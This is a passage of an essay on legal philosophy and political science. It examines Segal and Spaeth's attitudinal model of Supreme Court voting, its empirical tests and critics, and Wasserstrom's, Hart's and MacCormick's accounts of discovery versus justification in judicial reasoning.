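The theory depends on some unusual features of the Supreme Court, which Lee Epstein listed in her introduction to a 2003 symposium on the book in the newsletter *Law and Courts*. The justices answer to no voters, have no ambition for higher office, and sit on a court of last resort that chooses its own cases. Segal (1983), in his dissertation *Predicting Supreme Court Cases Probabilistically*, had already considered who might punish a justice for a vote and found hardly anyone. The House of Representatives had impeached only one justice,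 Samuel Chase, and the Senate didn't remove him. A president could offer a justice a better job in return for favorable votes, but few such jobs exist.

Segal then asked whether the law could compel a justice to vote a particular way. If all the precedents favor one side, the parties usually don't go to court, so the cases that reach the justices tend to have precedents on both sides. A justice can also get around an unfavorable precedent in several ways. One is to distinguish it by finding a difference in the facts that makes it inapplicable. In 1968 the Court let a state supply textbooks to pupils at religious schools. Three years later it refused to let another state pay part of the salaries of teachers of secular subjects at such schools, because anyone can check what a textbook contains but not how a teacher will handle a subject. Segal found that distinction reasonable. In 1973 the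 Court also rejected funding for school repairs, because nothing guaranteed that the schools would spend the money on repairs. A justice can also ignore a precedent. When the Court upheld a ten-hour day for factory workers in 1917, its opinion didn't mention its contrary ruling in *Lochner* twelve years earlier.

Segal recognized that this showed only that justices can follow their policy preferences, and that he needed voting data to show that they do.

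Segal and Spaeth wanted a theory that could turn out to be wrong, and they also object to legal explanations of votes on that ground. Each side in a Supreme Court case can usually cite precedents and claim support from the text or the framers' intent. If nobody can measure in advance which side has the better legal case, "the law" can explain any result after the fact. Frank's S × P = D is useless for prediction for the same reason.

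### What they think opinions are for

According to Segal and Spaeth, appellate courts write opinions because their decisions affect people outside the lawsuit, who need to know what will happen to them if they do something similar. This is one of the two reasons Dewey gives for courts to write opinions. Segal and Spaeth take it seriously, and elsewhere in their book they call the opinion of the Court the core of its policymaking.

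They don't accept the opinion as evidence of why anyone voted. In their reply to the 2003 symposium, they point out that justices use the same legal rule to support opposite outcomes, and they suggest that the stated explanation may hide the preference behind it. They also scorn judges who say that they only find the law. After quoting Justice Antonin Scalia to that effect, they remark, "Apparently, intelligence does not preclude self-deception." If this is self-deception, a justice may sincerely believe the reasons in her opinion.

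### Cases and justices on one line

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, for example, forbids "unreasonable" police searches. The model places every search on a line by severity, from a quick pat-down in the street to officers ransacking a bedroom. The facts determine the search's position, x. Each justice has a cut-point, c, the most severe search she will tolerate. She votes to uphold the search if x is less than c and to reject it if x is greater than c. A liberal justice, in this area of law, has a low cut-point.

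Real justices aren't that consistent, and researchers can't measure severity exactly, so in practice they estimate probabilities. A logistic version looks like this:

P(uphold) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − x))

If a search falls exactly on a justice's cut-point, c − x is zero and the probability is one half. The probability approaches 1 as the search gets milder and 0 as the search gets more severe.

Suppose that a full search counts for 1 point of severity, that searching a home adds 2, and that having a warrant takes off 1.5. (All these numbers are invented.) A full search of a home then has a severity of 3 without a warrant and 1.5 with one. Three justices with different cut-points would respond as follows:

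| Justice | Cut-point | Chance of upholding, no warrant | Chance of upholding, warrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 1 | 12% | 38% |
| Moderate | 2 | 27% | 62% |
| Conservative | 4 | 73% | 92% |

Under the simple rule without probabilities, a Court with four of these liberals, one moderate and four of these conservatives would reject the search by five votes to four if the police had no warrant. It would uphold the search by five to four if they had one, because only the moderate would change sides.

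Most lawyers would say that the law made the difference here, because the Fourth Amendment is largely about warrants. Segal and Spaeth would say that the warrant is a fact, and that it matters to the moderate because of his attitude to searches. Both descriptions fit the table. In the 2003 symposium, Herbert Kritzer, a political scientist who thinks law does influence the justices, stressed that the attitudinal model has always included case facts as well as attitudes. When the model predicts well, part of its success may therefore come from facts that matter because of the law.

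### The search cases

Segal's dissertation tested this kind of model on 123 Supreme Court decisions about searches from 1962 to 1981. Legal scholars had called these cases a mess. He recorded where each search took place, whether it was a full search, whether the police had a warrant, whether they had made a lawful arrest, and whether a few recognized exceptions applied. He also recorded how many appointees of Presidents Nixon and Ford had replaced justices who sat under Chief Justice Earl Warren. He then used probit, a close relative of the logistic formula, to estimate how much each factor raised or lowered the chance that the Court would uphold the search.

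The police generally need "probable cause", meaning good grounds for suspicion, and the Court often states in its opinions whether they had it. Segal chose not to use the Court's finding because, he wrote, nobody could tell whether a justice's view on probable cause came before the vote and caused it, or came afterwards to justify it. He tried the lower court's finding instead, but it had no predictive value.

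The other factors predicted the decisions well. The model classified 76 percent of the decisions correctly, compared with 54 percent for always guessing that the Court would uphold the search. A search with an 85 percent chance of being upheld at someone else's house had only a 10 percent chance at the defendant's own. A warrant raised a search's chance of being upheld from 50 percent to 83 percent. Segal had estimated the weights from these same cases, so the 76 percent figure probably slightly overstates how well the model would predict new ones.

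The result is odd for a theory of policy preferences because it roughly matches what the Court's opinions said the law was. Homes got the most protection, then businesses, then cars, then the defendant's person, and a search during a lawful arrest was much easier to defend than one without an arrest. In an article with the same title as the dissertation, Segal (1984) even called his design "a legal model". The evidence that attitudes mattered came from changes in the Court's membership. Segal estimated that replacing five justices moved the Court toward upholding searches by almost as much as a warrant did, although the Fourth Amendment had stayed the same.

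### Scores from newspaper editorials

To show that preferences drive votes, a researcher has to measure the preferences without looking at the votes. Otherwise she would be saying that Marshall voted liberally because he was liberal, and that we know he was liberal from how he voted. *Ideological Values and the Votes of Justices Revisited* describes this circularity as having seemed intractable. Segal and Cover (1989), in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices*, avoided it by using newspaper editorials to measure the justices' preferences.

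Segal and Albert Cover collected what four newspapers wrote about each nominee between the president's nomination and the Senate's vote. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* leaned left, and the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* leaned right. Segal and Cover coded each paragraph on the nominee's politics as liberal, moderate or conservative, then subtracted the conservative share from the liberal share to get a score between −1 and +1. A nominee with six liberal paragraphs, two moderate ones and two conservative ones would get +0.4. They compared these scores with how often each justice later voted for the liberal side in civil liberties cases.

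For the eighteen justices from Earl Warren to Anthony Kennedy, the correlation was 0.80. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means that the points fall exactly on a rising line.) *All Relationships Dissipate Except This* (Segal 2017) reports the results of later tests. The correlation fell to 0.69 when Segal and his colleagues extended the data back to 1946, and was 0.76 for the terms from 1953 to 1999. For all votes by the eight justices sitting just before the 2016 term, it was 0.94. Psychologists who compare people's attitudes with their behavior typically find correlations of about 0.3.

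The 0.94 correlation is striking, though it comes from eight justices, and the comparison with psychology is a bit generous. Each justice's figure averages a great many votes, which removes most of the noise that weakens correlations in studies of single acts. A correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the justices are. The scores could line up almost perfectly even if the most liberal justice voted liberally 55 percent of the time, the most conservative 45 percent, and the others were evenly spaced between them. The editorials predict very well which justices will vote more liberally than others, but are less useful for predicting how a justice will vote in a particular case.

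Howard Gillman, another critic in the symposium, accused Segal and Spaeth of choosing the cases that suited them. The 0.76 correlation covered only civil liberties cases, where liberals and conservatives disagree most openly, and Gillman challenged them to try a sample of all kinds of cases. When they included every case since 1953, the correlation fell from 0.758 to 0.757.

This answered Gillman's challenge but not his more interesting evidence, which came from their own book. Marshall voted to strike down 21 percent of the liberal laws the Court reviewed, and William Brennan, another strong liberal, voted to strike down 36 percent. Rehnquist voted to strike down 40 percent, hardly more than Brennan. All but four of the justices voted to uphold at least half of federal agencies' liberal actions and at least half of their conservative ones. Some of these percentages come from tiny samples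 (Brennan's is four laws out of eleven), but they suggest that justices often let stand things they would have voted against as legislators. Cameron and Park, in *How Will They Vote?*, note that earlier research had found nominees' later behavior hard to predict outside civil liberties. They predicted it better by combining the editorial scores with a measure of ideology that political scientists use for members of Congress.

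Gillman also worried that Spaeth, who had spent his career on the attitudinal model, had built the database that labels each vote liberal or conservative. In *Bush v. Gore*, the 2000 case that settled a presidential election, the majority relied on equal protection, usually a liberal cause, and the winner was a Republican. Spaeth coded the decision as conservative, as most people would, but he agreed that he had no fixed rule for whether to code by the legal claim or by who won. Segal and Spaeth replied that checks of the database had found the coding of the Court's decisions more than 98 percent reliable.

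### Do dissenters come round?

In *Majority Rule or Minority Will* (1999), Spaeth and Segal tested whether precedent influences justices who disagree with it. They studied how justices who had dissented from a ruling voted when the issue returned. The later votes of justices who had joined the majority couldn't separate precedent from preference, because both favored the same outcome. Spaeth and Segal counted a dissenter's later vote as the effect of precedent if she applied the ruling, and as preference if she kept voting as she had in dissent.

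Justices who dissented from a precedent seldom accepted it in later cases. Segal adds that the two men found no sign that justices had respected precedent more in the past.

This is the best evidence that precedent doesn't bind the justices in the ordinary sense, but it is weaker evidence that policy preferences determine their votes instead. Segal's dissertation quotes Justice William Douglas, who thought a judge swears to uphold the Constitution and not "the gloss which his predecessors may have put on it". A justice who sincerely believed this would keep dissenting for a legal reason, and Spaeth and Segal would count all those votes as preference. The test also misses any precedent so well settled that no one brings another case about it.

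### A forecasting contest

Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, complained that scholars of the Court nearly always explained past cases and hardly ever predicted new ones. So they compared two sets of predictions for every case argued in the term that began in October 2002, all recorded before oral argument. A statistical model made one set using general features of each case, disregarding the specific law and facts. Legal specialists made the other and could use anything they knew.

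*The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* reports that the model correctly predicted whether the Court would affirm or reverse in 75 percent of cases, and the experts in 59.1 percent. The model did better mainly because it was good at predicting the votes of Kennedy and Sandra Day O'Connor, the moderates who often decided the result. The experts were most accurate on the justices at the ideological extremes.

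Frank had conceded that able lawyers can usually predict appeals, but they could barely predict this court's decisions, perhaps because the justices pick the appeals that lawyers find hard. The experts knew everything the model left out, and their predictions were still worse. Either the legal details mattered less than lawyers think, or the experts misjudged how the moderates would respond to those details.

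But 75 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the Court reverses most of the decisions it agrees to review. Someone who always guessed "reverse" would be right well over half the time. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016) explains that the same nine justices had sat together since 1994, which gave the model an unusually large set of votes to learn from, and that the result may not carry over to other periods. The contest also measured how consistently the justices voted, not why they voted as they did, since a justice who always applied the same legal theory would be as easy to predict as one who always followed a party platform.

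### Easy cases and lower courts

According to *Attitudes About Attitudes*, a law review essay on Segal and Spaeth, law professors mostly believe that the law constrains the Court and political scientists mostly don't, so neither group finds much of interest in what the other says about the Court. The two sides disagree less once they specify which cases they mean.

Cardozo thought that most cases on his own court's docket could go only one way. Supreme Court justices can decline such cases, and usually do. Their votes in the cases they accept could therefore be strongly linked to ideology even if the law settles nearly every dispute that never reaches them. Segal and Spaeth don't deny this, since they think control of the docket is one reason the justices are free to vote by their policy preferences.

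The attitudinal model fits lower courts less well. Gillman cites figures from Harry Edwards, a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., for 1995 to 1997. Judges there dissented in only 2 to 3 percent of all cases, and in 11 to 13 percent of those with a published opinion. Of 94 dissents, 47 set a judge appointed by one party's president against two appointed by the other's. Some judges may have kept quiet to stay on good terms with colleagues, so their agreement is only partial evidence that they were following the law. Still, they should have disagreed much more often if they had simply been voting their politics. Segal and Spaeth accept the poorer fit, but they compare faulting the model for it to faulting theories of presidents for failing to explain school superintendents.

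Unanimous decisions are a harder objection to dismiss, because the Supreme Court itself produces many of them. In the spatial model, the justices agree when a case falls on the same side of all nine cut-points. That is always possible, but they would also agree if the law were clear and all nine followed it. Kritzer examined unanimous cases and found the attitudinal explanation very hard to believe. Segal and Spaeth replied that something else might be going on, that they didn't know, and that they would keep their theory until someone produced evidence. That seems methodologically fair, but it means unanimous cases don't support the model either.

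### Policy or legal philosophy

The most serious objection is that the scores, though they do correlate with votes, may not measure policy preferences alone. An editorial writer who calls a nominee conservative may mean that the nominee dislikes criminals, or that he reads the Constitution as giving them few rights. Either nominee would get the same score and cast much the same votes. Gillman argued that a judge who votes on her best understanding of the law is following the law, even if her politics shaped that understanding. Judges with different politics will then disagree in good faith, and ideology will predict their votes.

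Segal and Spaeth's best evidence that votes follow policy preferences rather than legal philosophy is *Bush v. Gore*. The five conservatives had usually been skeptical of equal protection claims and protective of the states, yet they relied on equal protection to overrule a state's highest court. The two most liberal justices, who usually supported such claims, saw no violation. These votes exactly matched the justices' preferences about the winner and were roughly the reverse of what their legal philosophies would have predicted. Gillman agreed that the majority probably didn't believe what it wrote. But one case can't show whether it was a scandal because it was exceptional, as he thought, or a clear example of what the justices do all the time, as Segal and Spaeth thought.

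A good test has to separate the influence of policy preferences from the influence of law. Kritzer and his colleague Mark Richards tried to do this with the search cases. In 1983 and 1984 the Court relaxed several of its search rules, including the one on when a tip from an informant gives police probable cause. Before the change, a lower court's finding of probable cause had no measurable effect on the justices' votes. Afterwards it made them more likely to uphold the search, and the place of the search mattered less. These differences remained when Kritzer and Richards looked only at justices who were on the Court in 1983–84, so new appointments can't fully explain them.

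Segal and Spaeth replied that the Court had written the new rules because it was conservative, and that if it had been moving steadily to the right, any dividing date would have shown a difference. They proposed a sharper test using justices who opposed a new rule. If the facts the rule makes relevant begin to affect such a justice's votes only after the Court adopts it, the law has influenced her.

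Michael Bailey and Forrest Maltzman approached the same problem in *The Constrained Court* (2011) by comparing justices with politicians. Presidents and members of Congress often take public positions on the cases that the justices decide, but they aren't expected to follow precedent. Bailey and Maltzman used those positions to place politicians and justices on a common scale, then checked whether justices voted differently from politicians of similar ideology when a legal principle was at stake. They found that precedent and deference to Congress moved many justices away from their policy preferences, though by different amounts. Politicians also take positions to please voters, so their positions are an imperfect guide to what a justice would want if she ignored the law. The comparison still comes closer to separating policy from law than the correlations do. It suggests that preferences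 explain a large part of how justices vote, but not all of it.

### What is left of the hunch

Segal and Spaeth keep the realists' suspicion that the reasons in an opinion don't explain the vote. They also keep Frank's idea that the result depends on who is judging, but they reduce his "personality" to policy preferences. In their model, a magistrate's leniency toward drunks would be a high cut-point, and a judge's reaction to a witness's cough would appear only as random error, though Supreme Court justices almost never hear witnesses.

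The attitudinal model takes facts and attitudes as inputs and gives a vote as output, with no account of the brooding and flash of feeling that Hutcheson described. Justices sometimes switch sides between their private conference and the final decision, but the model has to match only the final vote. It also leaves out much of what goes into the opinion. James Spriggs, another contributor to the symposium, objected that justices care more about the rule an opinion lays down than about which party wins, and that a liberal vote can go with any of several rules. Segal and Spaeth agreed that opinions make the policy, but they thought Spriggs was asking for a way to measure words with numbers.

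Suppose one justice believes, after years of study, that the Fourth Amendment forbids almost every search of a home without a warrant. She reads both briefs with an open mind, works through the precedents, and usually votes against the police. Another dislikes the police, makes up his mind in two minutes and has a clerk find the citations. If their cut-points are the same, the model predicts the same votes for both, equally accurately, even though her opinion gives her real reasons and his is a rationalization. Segal and Spaeth don't claim they can tell the two apart. They suspect that people who want a conclusion tend to find the arguments for it convincing, but describe their position on whether justices do this as "one of agnosticism".

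## Wasserstrom: how a verdict is reached does not settle whether it is justified

In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), Richard Wasserstrom separated discovery, the process by which someone arrives at a verdict, from justification, which means showing that good reasons support the verdict, however anyone arrived at it. This distinction gives a reason to think we can assess whether a verdict is justified without knowing how a justice reached it. The justice who studies the Fourth Amendment for years and the one who sends a clerk for citations cast the same votes, and Segal and Spaeth's model doesn't distinguish between them. If both sign the same opinion, its arguments are equally good for both. Wasserstrom thought Hutcheson and Frank had described discovery and then drawn conclusions about justification.

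### The distinction in philosophy of science

Philosophers of science had been using this distinction for more than twenty years. Hans Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, gave it its English names, the context of discovery and the context of justification. He had noticed that even the best scientists think vaguely and skip steps that a complete argument would need. A theory of knowledge therefore can't be logically complete and also match what goes on in someone's head. Reichenbach left actual thinking to psychologists and gave philosophers a tidier substitute to study, which he called a rational reconstruction. It is roughly the form in which a mathematician publishes a proof, rather than the way she found it. He thought nobody could fairly object to a reconstruction because "actual thinking does not conform to it", which is much the same objection the realists had made to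 judicial opinions.

Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, points out that a rational reconstruction, as Reichenbach meant it, can contain logical errors. Setting out a scientist's argument in good order therefore doesn't show that the argument is good. Similarly, a court's opinion can be orderly and still be bad law.

Karl Popper had published a similar idea in German in 1934. Popper (1959) writes in the English version of *The Problem of Induction* that inventing a theory neither calls for logical analysis nor allows it. A psychologist may want to know how the theory occurred to someone, but a philosopher wants to know whether it can be tested and whether it contradicts other things we accept. Scientists test a theory by deducing predictions from it and comparing them with the results of experiments. A failed prediction counts against the theory, and a successful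 one lets it survive only for the time being.

Penicillin is an example of luck followed by testing. In 1928 a stray mould got into one of Alexander Fleming's dishes of bacteria, and he noticed that the bacteria near it were dying. In 1940 a team at Oxford gave eight mice a lethal infection and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning the untreated mice were dead and the treated ones were alive. This result was evidence that penicillin worked, regardless of how the mould had got into Fleming's dish.

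Fleming, though, had spent years looking for substances that kill bacteria, so his discovery wasn't blind luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the nineteenth-century philosopher of science William Whewell thought that no rule could produce the "happy thought" behind a discovery, but he compared the lucky accident to a spark that fires a gun someone has already loaded and aimed. Hutcheson, who also wrote about sparks, likewise spent a good deal of time preparing for his hunches.

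### The argument against the realists

Wasserstrom's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Hutcheson and Frank offer judges' reports about themselves, together with psychologists' findings about people in general. This is evidence about how judges come to favor a verdict, which is discovery.
2. They conclude that rules and logic do little work, and that feeling or personality decides cases. If this means that legal arguments don't really support verdicts, it is a claim about justification.
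3. A conclusion that someone reached by hunch or by accident can still have good reasons behind it, and she can refuse to act on it until she has found them.
4. So the evidence about hunches doesn't show that legal arguments fail to support verdicts.

Wasserstrom supports the third step with an imagined scientist, in a passage that Anderson (1992) quotes at length in *"Discovery" in Judicial Decision-Making*. The scientist writes 1,000 chemical combinations on slips of paper, puts them in a hat, draws one and announces that it is a vaccine against cancer. This would be a ridiculous way to do research, but other scientists would still have to test the vaccine to find out whether it works, and knowing how it was chosen wouldn't help them.

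Wasserstrom also objects to an inference he finds in Holmes and Frank, who correctly observe that logic alone can't determine which premises a judge should use, but seem to conclude that the choice must be arbitrary. A judge can have better or worse reasons for a premise without being able to deduce it. For example, no one can prove by logic that travelers should look for trains before crossing a railway, but it is easy to say why courts would want them to.

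The argument is valid, but more of the realists' position survives it than Wasserstrom's summary suggests. Anderson complains that Wasserstrom makes Frank's view cruder than it was. Anderson counts five activities in Frank's and Dewey's accounts: brooding, having a hunch, checking it, reaching a judgment, and presenting it. Wasserstrom himself says his description of justification matches Frank's description of checking. So Wasserstrom and Frank agree that a sensible judge checks the hunch, and disagree mainly about how much the checking is worth.

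"Rules do no work" can also mean that rules have no effect on verdicts. That would be true if judges always kept their first hunch and always found a respectable argument for it, even if their arguments were excellent. To rule this out, Wasserstrom needs evidence that judges sometimes give up a hunch because they can't find good enough reasons for it. His evidence is thin. In the passage Anderson quotes, he says that "some judges have thought they must" be able to derive the decision from more general premises and give good reasons for those premises. Hutcheson's admission that an opinion has to pass muster offers similar support, but neither remark shows how often judges change their minds.

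The scientist with the hat can't decide whether the people she vaccinates get cancer, but a trial judge decides which facts she will apply the rule to. The judge who told Frank that he had decided to "lick him on the facts" could still have written an opinion with a sound rule and faultless logic. Wasserstrom has a good answer to people who doubt that rules can support verdicts, but a much weaker one to Frank's doubts about facts.

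### Precedent, equity and the two-level test

Wasserstrom spends most of his book on what justifies a verdict if hunches don't. He compares three procedures a court could use.

A court that decides by precedent alone treats a verdict as justified if it follows from a rule already in force, whether or not the rule is a good one. This lets people predict what courts will do and rely on it, gives similar litigants similar treatment, and spares judges from reopening settled questions. But a judge who follows this procedure must apply a rule even when she can see that it is doing harm. Precedent also can't justify the decision that created the rule, since that court had no earlier rule to follow.

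A court that decides by equity alone treats a verdict as justified if it is the best outcome for the parties in front of it. (Wasserstrom uses "equity" to mean doing justice in the particular case, not the historical body of English law with the same name.) Such a court never has to ruin someone because a bad rule requires it, but its decisions give other people very little to plan by. If a judge lets a poor widow out of a contract, that may be right for her but may also make people less willing to sign contracts with other poor widows.

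The two-level test combines parts of both. At the lower level, the verdict must follow from a rule, so a judge can't defend it by its own good effects. At the upper level, the rule must be defensible by its consequences, meaning that having courts apply it does more good than having them apply any rival rule. Utilitarians, who hold that people should do whatever produces the best results, disagree about how to apply that standard. Equity by itself resembles "extreme" utilitarianism, which applies the standard to each act. The two-level test resembles "restricted" utilitarianism, which applies it to rules and judges acts by the rules.

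A precedent still matters under the two-level test, because people may have relied on it when they signed leases and bought insurance, and disrupting those arrangements is one consequence of changing the rule. But this is only one consideration, and it is outweighed if the rule is bad enough.

### An ambulance in the park

In 1958 the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made up a rule banning vehicles from a park, and law students have argued about it ever since. Suppose an ambulance driver crosses the park to reach a man who has collapsed on the far side, and the police charge the driver under the rule. The magistrate reads the file and feels at once that she shouldn't fine him. She looks for reasons only after that, and thinks of several.

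| Reason for not fining him | Does the verdict follow from a rule? | Is the rule defensible? |
|---|---|---|
| He is a pleasant man with a family | Only from a rule that spares pleasant drivers with families | No, since their cars are as dangerous as anyone's |
| A fine would be unjust | No, this only repeats the hunch | There is no rule to defend |
| An ambulance isn't a vehicle | Yes | No, since crews could then drive across the grass to buy lunch |
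| The ban doesn't cover an ambulance on an emergency call when going round would cost dangerous time | Yes, if those are the facts | Probably, since it saves lives and lets few vehicles in |

Only the last reason passes at both levels. It would pass even if she had thought of it an hour after making up her mind, and even if the driver's pleasant manner had really persuaded her. In that second case, the verdict would be justified and her opinion would be a rationalization, and Wasserstrom would see no contradiction.

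The three procedures can lead to different verdicts if the same court fined a doctor five years ago for driving across the park to a patient, and said that the ban had no exceptions. Under precedent alone, the magistrate has to fine the ambulance driver too, unless she can find a relevant difference between an ambulance and a doctor's car. Under equity alone, she can let him go because a fine would hurt him and help nobody, and she needn't consider the next driver. Under the two-level test, she compares the rules that courts might apply from now on, including the harm that abandoning the rule from the doctor's case would do. If she chooses the emergency exception, she also has to accept that the doctor should not have been fined.

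The exception does create a problem for her, because a fire engine, a police car and a father whose child is choking could come after the ambulance. If she adds an exception for each, the rule eventually becomes "no vehicles unless letting this one in does more good than harm", which is equity again in the form of a rule. Wasserstrom can answer that such a rule would have worse consequences than a narrower one, because drivers would decide for themselves what counts as an emergency, and most would define it broadly. I expect that is true of almost any park, but it is a guess, and the two-level test needs many such guesses.

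The ban is still binding, though its exceptions are open-ended. In *The Exception Proves the Rule*, Holton recalls the legal maxim that an exception is evidence of a rule. A magistrate who spares the driver because he was on an emergency call implies that she would have fined him otherwise.

### Hart's chess player

Wasserstrom is willing to accept that the realists are right about how judges reach their decisions. Hart, in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), thinks they misread that process, because a person can follow a rule without thinking of it. An experienced chess player moves a bishop, and a driver stops at a red light, without first reciting the rule. A baby who pushed the same bishop to the same square would not be following the rule, even though the player didn't think about it either.

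According to Hart, the difference lies in how the adult behaves before and after the move. If someone challenges her, she will cite the rule. She has followed it before and will follow it later, and she criticizes anyone who breaks it, including herself. If someone had asked her beforehand what the right move was and why, she would have mentioned the rule if she answered honestly.

This is useful because outsiders can check much of it. If the magistrate really accepts an emergency exception, she should fine the ice-cream van next week and spare a rude ambulance driver next month. If she fines the rude driver, she was probably following something else. Hart admits that such tests can fail and that judges sometimes only pretend to have followed a rule. He imagines a society whose judges always decide by hunch and then pick a rule from a catalogue for show. But he thinks it "surely evident"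 that most real decisions aren't like that.

Hart offers no evidence for the word "most". Spaeth and Segal's study of dissenters is close to the kind of test he describes, and the justices did badly at following precedent, though some may have been following their own reading of the Constitution. Hart's test can show that a judge is following some rule, but that rule may not be the one the law gives her.

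The chess comparison also makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. The rule that a bishop moves diagonally has no exceptions, whereas the ambulance case is hard because the magistrate must decide what the exceptions are. Her hunch is much more like the chess player's when she fines an ordinary delivery van than when she lets the ambulance go.

Hart thought every rule had a fringe where its words don't settle the matter and courts have to choose. But he rejected the idea that rules must either bind like fetters or not exist at all. "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule," he writes. Someone who breaks a promise to visit a friend in order to look after a person who is dangerously ill hasn't shown that there is no rule about keeping promises.

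He also distinguishes a final verdict from a correct one. When a game has an official scorer, the scorer's ruling stands even if it is wrong, but the scorer is still supposed to apply the scoring rule. The same is true of a supreme court. If its verdicts were correct simply because nobody could overturn them, no further justification would be needed to show that they were correct.

### MacCormick's rival rulings

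Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher, adopted Wasserstrom's distinction in *Legal Reasoning and Legal Theory* (1978). His example of discovery is Archimedes, who had a flash of insight when his bathwater overflowed but still had to find out whether the idea was true. In court, as Anderson explains MacCormick's comparison, the lawyers' arguments take the place of such flashes. This differs from the hat because the judge doesn't have to come up with an answer herself. Each side brings one, and she chooses between them.

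MacCormick divides justification into two orders. In first-order justification, the judge deduces the verdict from a valid rule and the proven facts. MacCormick accepts the realists' point that this may not be enough, because two rival readings of a rule can each produce a valid deduction. For example, an ambulance driver on an emergency call would be fined if the ban covers every motor vehicle, but not if it excepts ambulances on such calls.

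Second-order justification is the choice between such readings. MacCormick, who had Popper in mind, says the judge should test them against each other in two ways. A ruling has to make sense in the world, so its consequences must be acceptable. It also has to make sense in the legal system, so it must be consistent with existing rules and fit the principles behind them. If traffic law already lets ambulances on emergency calls pass red lights, a similar exception for parks fits well.

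MacCormick's main addition to Wasserstrom is the requirement of fit. A judge who looked only at consequences might adopt a beneficial rule that contradicts a statute, which MacCormick's judge can't do. Anderson thinks this shows the theory's purpose, which was to keep judges from acting as legislators. MacCormick treated hunches as a danger that justification should contain. His account partly describes what judges do and partly advises them on what they should do, and even if the advice is sound, it isn't evidence that judges follow it.

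The comparison with Popper is also weaker than it looks. A failed prediction usually forces a scientist to accept a result she didn't want, whereas a judge decides for herself whether a ruling's consequences are acceptable, and she may be the same person who had the hunch.

### When opposite verdicts both pass

The two-level test has a weakness similar to the one Holmes saw in logic when he wrote in 1897, "You can give any conclusion a logical form." Another magistrate, who feels that the ambulance driver deserves a fine, could write that the council banned vehicles so that children could play without watching for traffic, and that drivers in a hurry are the most dangerous. The magistrate could add that the crew could have stopped at the gate and carried a stretcher, and that the council can write an exception if it wants one. The fine would then follow from a rule, and there are reasons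 to support the rule.

In principle, the two-level test should still show which verdict is justified, because only the better rule justifies a verdict. A magistrate who defends her own rule without comparing it with the other hasn't properly applied the test. But the comparison depends on how many minutes the shortcut saves and how often ambulances hit people in parks, and neither magistrate has those figures. Two honest people could reach different conclusions, and most lawyers would accept either opinion.

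Suppose that a court hears 100 cases, and that in 70 of them an acceptable opinion could be written for only one verdict. Judges who honestly test their verdicts will agree in those 70, whatever their initial hunches. In the other 30, a judge will find adequate reasons for whichever side she favored at the start, tenant or landlord, and can sincerely report that her verdict passed the test. The reasons therefore explain the verdicts in the 70 cases, but something else has to explain why a judge chose one side over the other in the 30.

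This is the realists' best reply, and Tulin's drunk-driving cases fit it. Georgia's and Iowa's readings of assault law were both respectable, and the penalties explained which reading each court chose.

Wasserstrom's defenders can accept nearly all of this. A justification shows that a verdict has good support, and it doesn't also have to explain why the judge chose that verdict over another well-supported one. But they can't accept the stronger claim that every verdict can be justified, because then justification wouldn't distinguish good verdicts from bad ones. Wellman (1985), in *Practical Reasoning and Judicial Justification*, answers that claim by pointing out that lawyers who disagree about an opinion argue over whether its reasoning is valid, rather than just reporting different reactions, as people do with oysters. Such arguments make sense only if the lawyers assume a common standard.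 Wellman compares this standard to a grammar, which speakers use to reject ungrammatical sentences even if they can't state the rules.

Lawyers could assume they share a standard without having one, just as astrologers argue about who has read a chart correctly. The comparison with grammar is more persuasive because agreement can be counted. Speakers of a language agree about most sentences and argue over a few. If lawyers who dislike a verdict still often concede that the opinion is sound, they share a standard that affects how they judge opinions.

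### Do discovery and justification interlock?

Some critics doubt that discovery and justification can be separated at all. Zenon Bankowski, writing about juries in 1988, began with the word "discovery". In Anderson's summary, he argues that nobody calls an untested drug a discovery. On this view, a discovery is something that has passed its tests, so discovery must include justification. Popper had already allowed for this when he wrote of the tests by which an inspiration "may be discovered to be a discovery". His argument depends only on a difference between having an idea and testing it, whatever we call them.

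Anderson's own objection is that testing an answer takes insight too. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Lonergan, who studied how people solve problems. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, recounts that Anderson considered using "discovery" for the stage of understanding a problem and "justification" for the stage of testing an answer. He gave this up because someone who tests an answer has to see that the evidence is sufficient, and this insight can come as suddenly as the answer did. For example, the magistrate may suddenly notice that the emergency exception would also cover a fire engine, and realize that this counts in the exception's favor.

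He is surely right about the psychology, and we should give up the picture of a wild hunch followed by a cool inspection. But a flash of insight about the fire engine doesn't make the argument good. Someone else can read the argument and decide whether fire engines count in favor of the exception.

In *Discovery and Justification in Science and Law*, Golding (1984) came to the question from philosophy of science, where critics had attacked the distinction from two directions. He used their attacks to re-examine the realists' account of judging, which he suspected more people supported than would openly admit, but he didn't try to settle the dispute in philosophy of science.

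Part of the trouble is that people use the same words for different things. Silveira proposes dividing discovery and justification into reasons, acts and processes. Applied to the magistrate, his scheme looks like this:

| | Discovery | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | What moved her, such as the emergency or the driver's manner | The arguments for an emergency exception |
| Acts | The flash of feeling that he should go free | Stating the arguments in an opinion |
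| Processes | Asking questions and testing tentative answers | Looking for arguments that will support the verdict |

Having a feeling and writing an opinion are different acts. The reasons can be the same, and they are if the emergency moved her. The processes overlap whenever she looks for arguments before she has fully made up her mind. So a critic who says that the two interlock and a defender who says that they are distinct may both be right, because they may be describing different rows.

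Aufrecht describes a simpler defense of the distinction, from the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene. He treats discovery and justification as two questions about the same claim, how someone came to accept it and whether it is justified, rather than as two stages in time. A person can ask both questions at any moment, even about a judge who guesses and tests at once. Aufrecht finds this version useful but doubts that it is the core on which everyone agrees, because Reichenbach's own version doesn't fit it. That historical doubt matters little for judges, because Wasserstrom's argument requires only that explaining how a judge reached a verdict doesn't by itself settle whether the verdict is justified.

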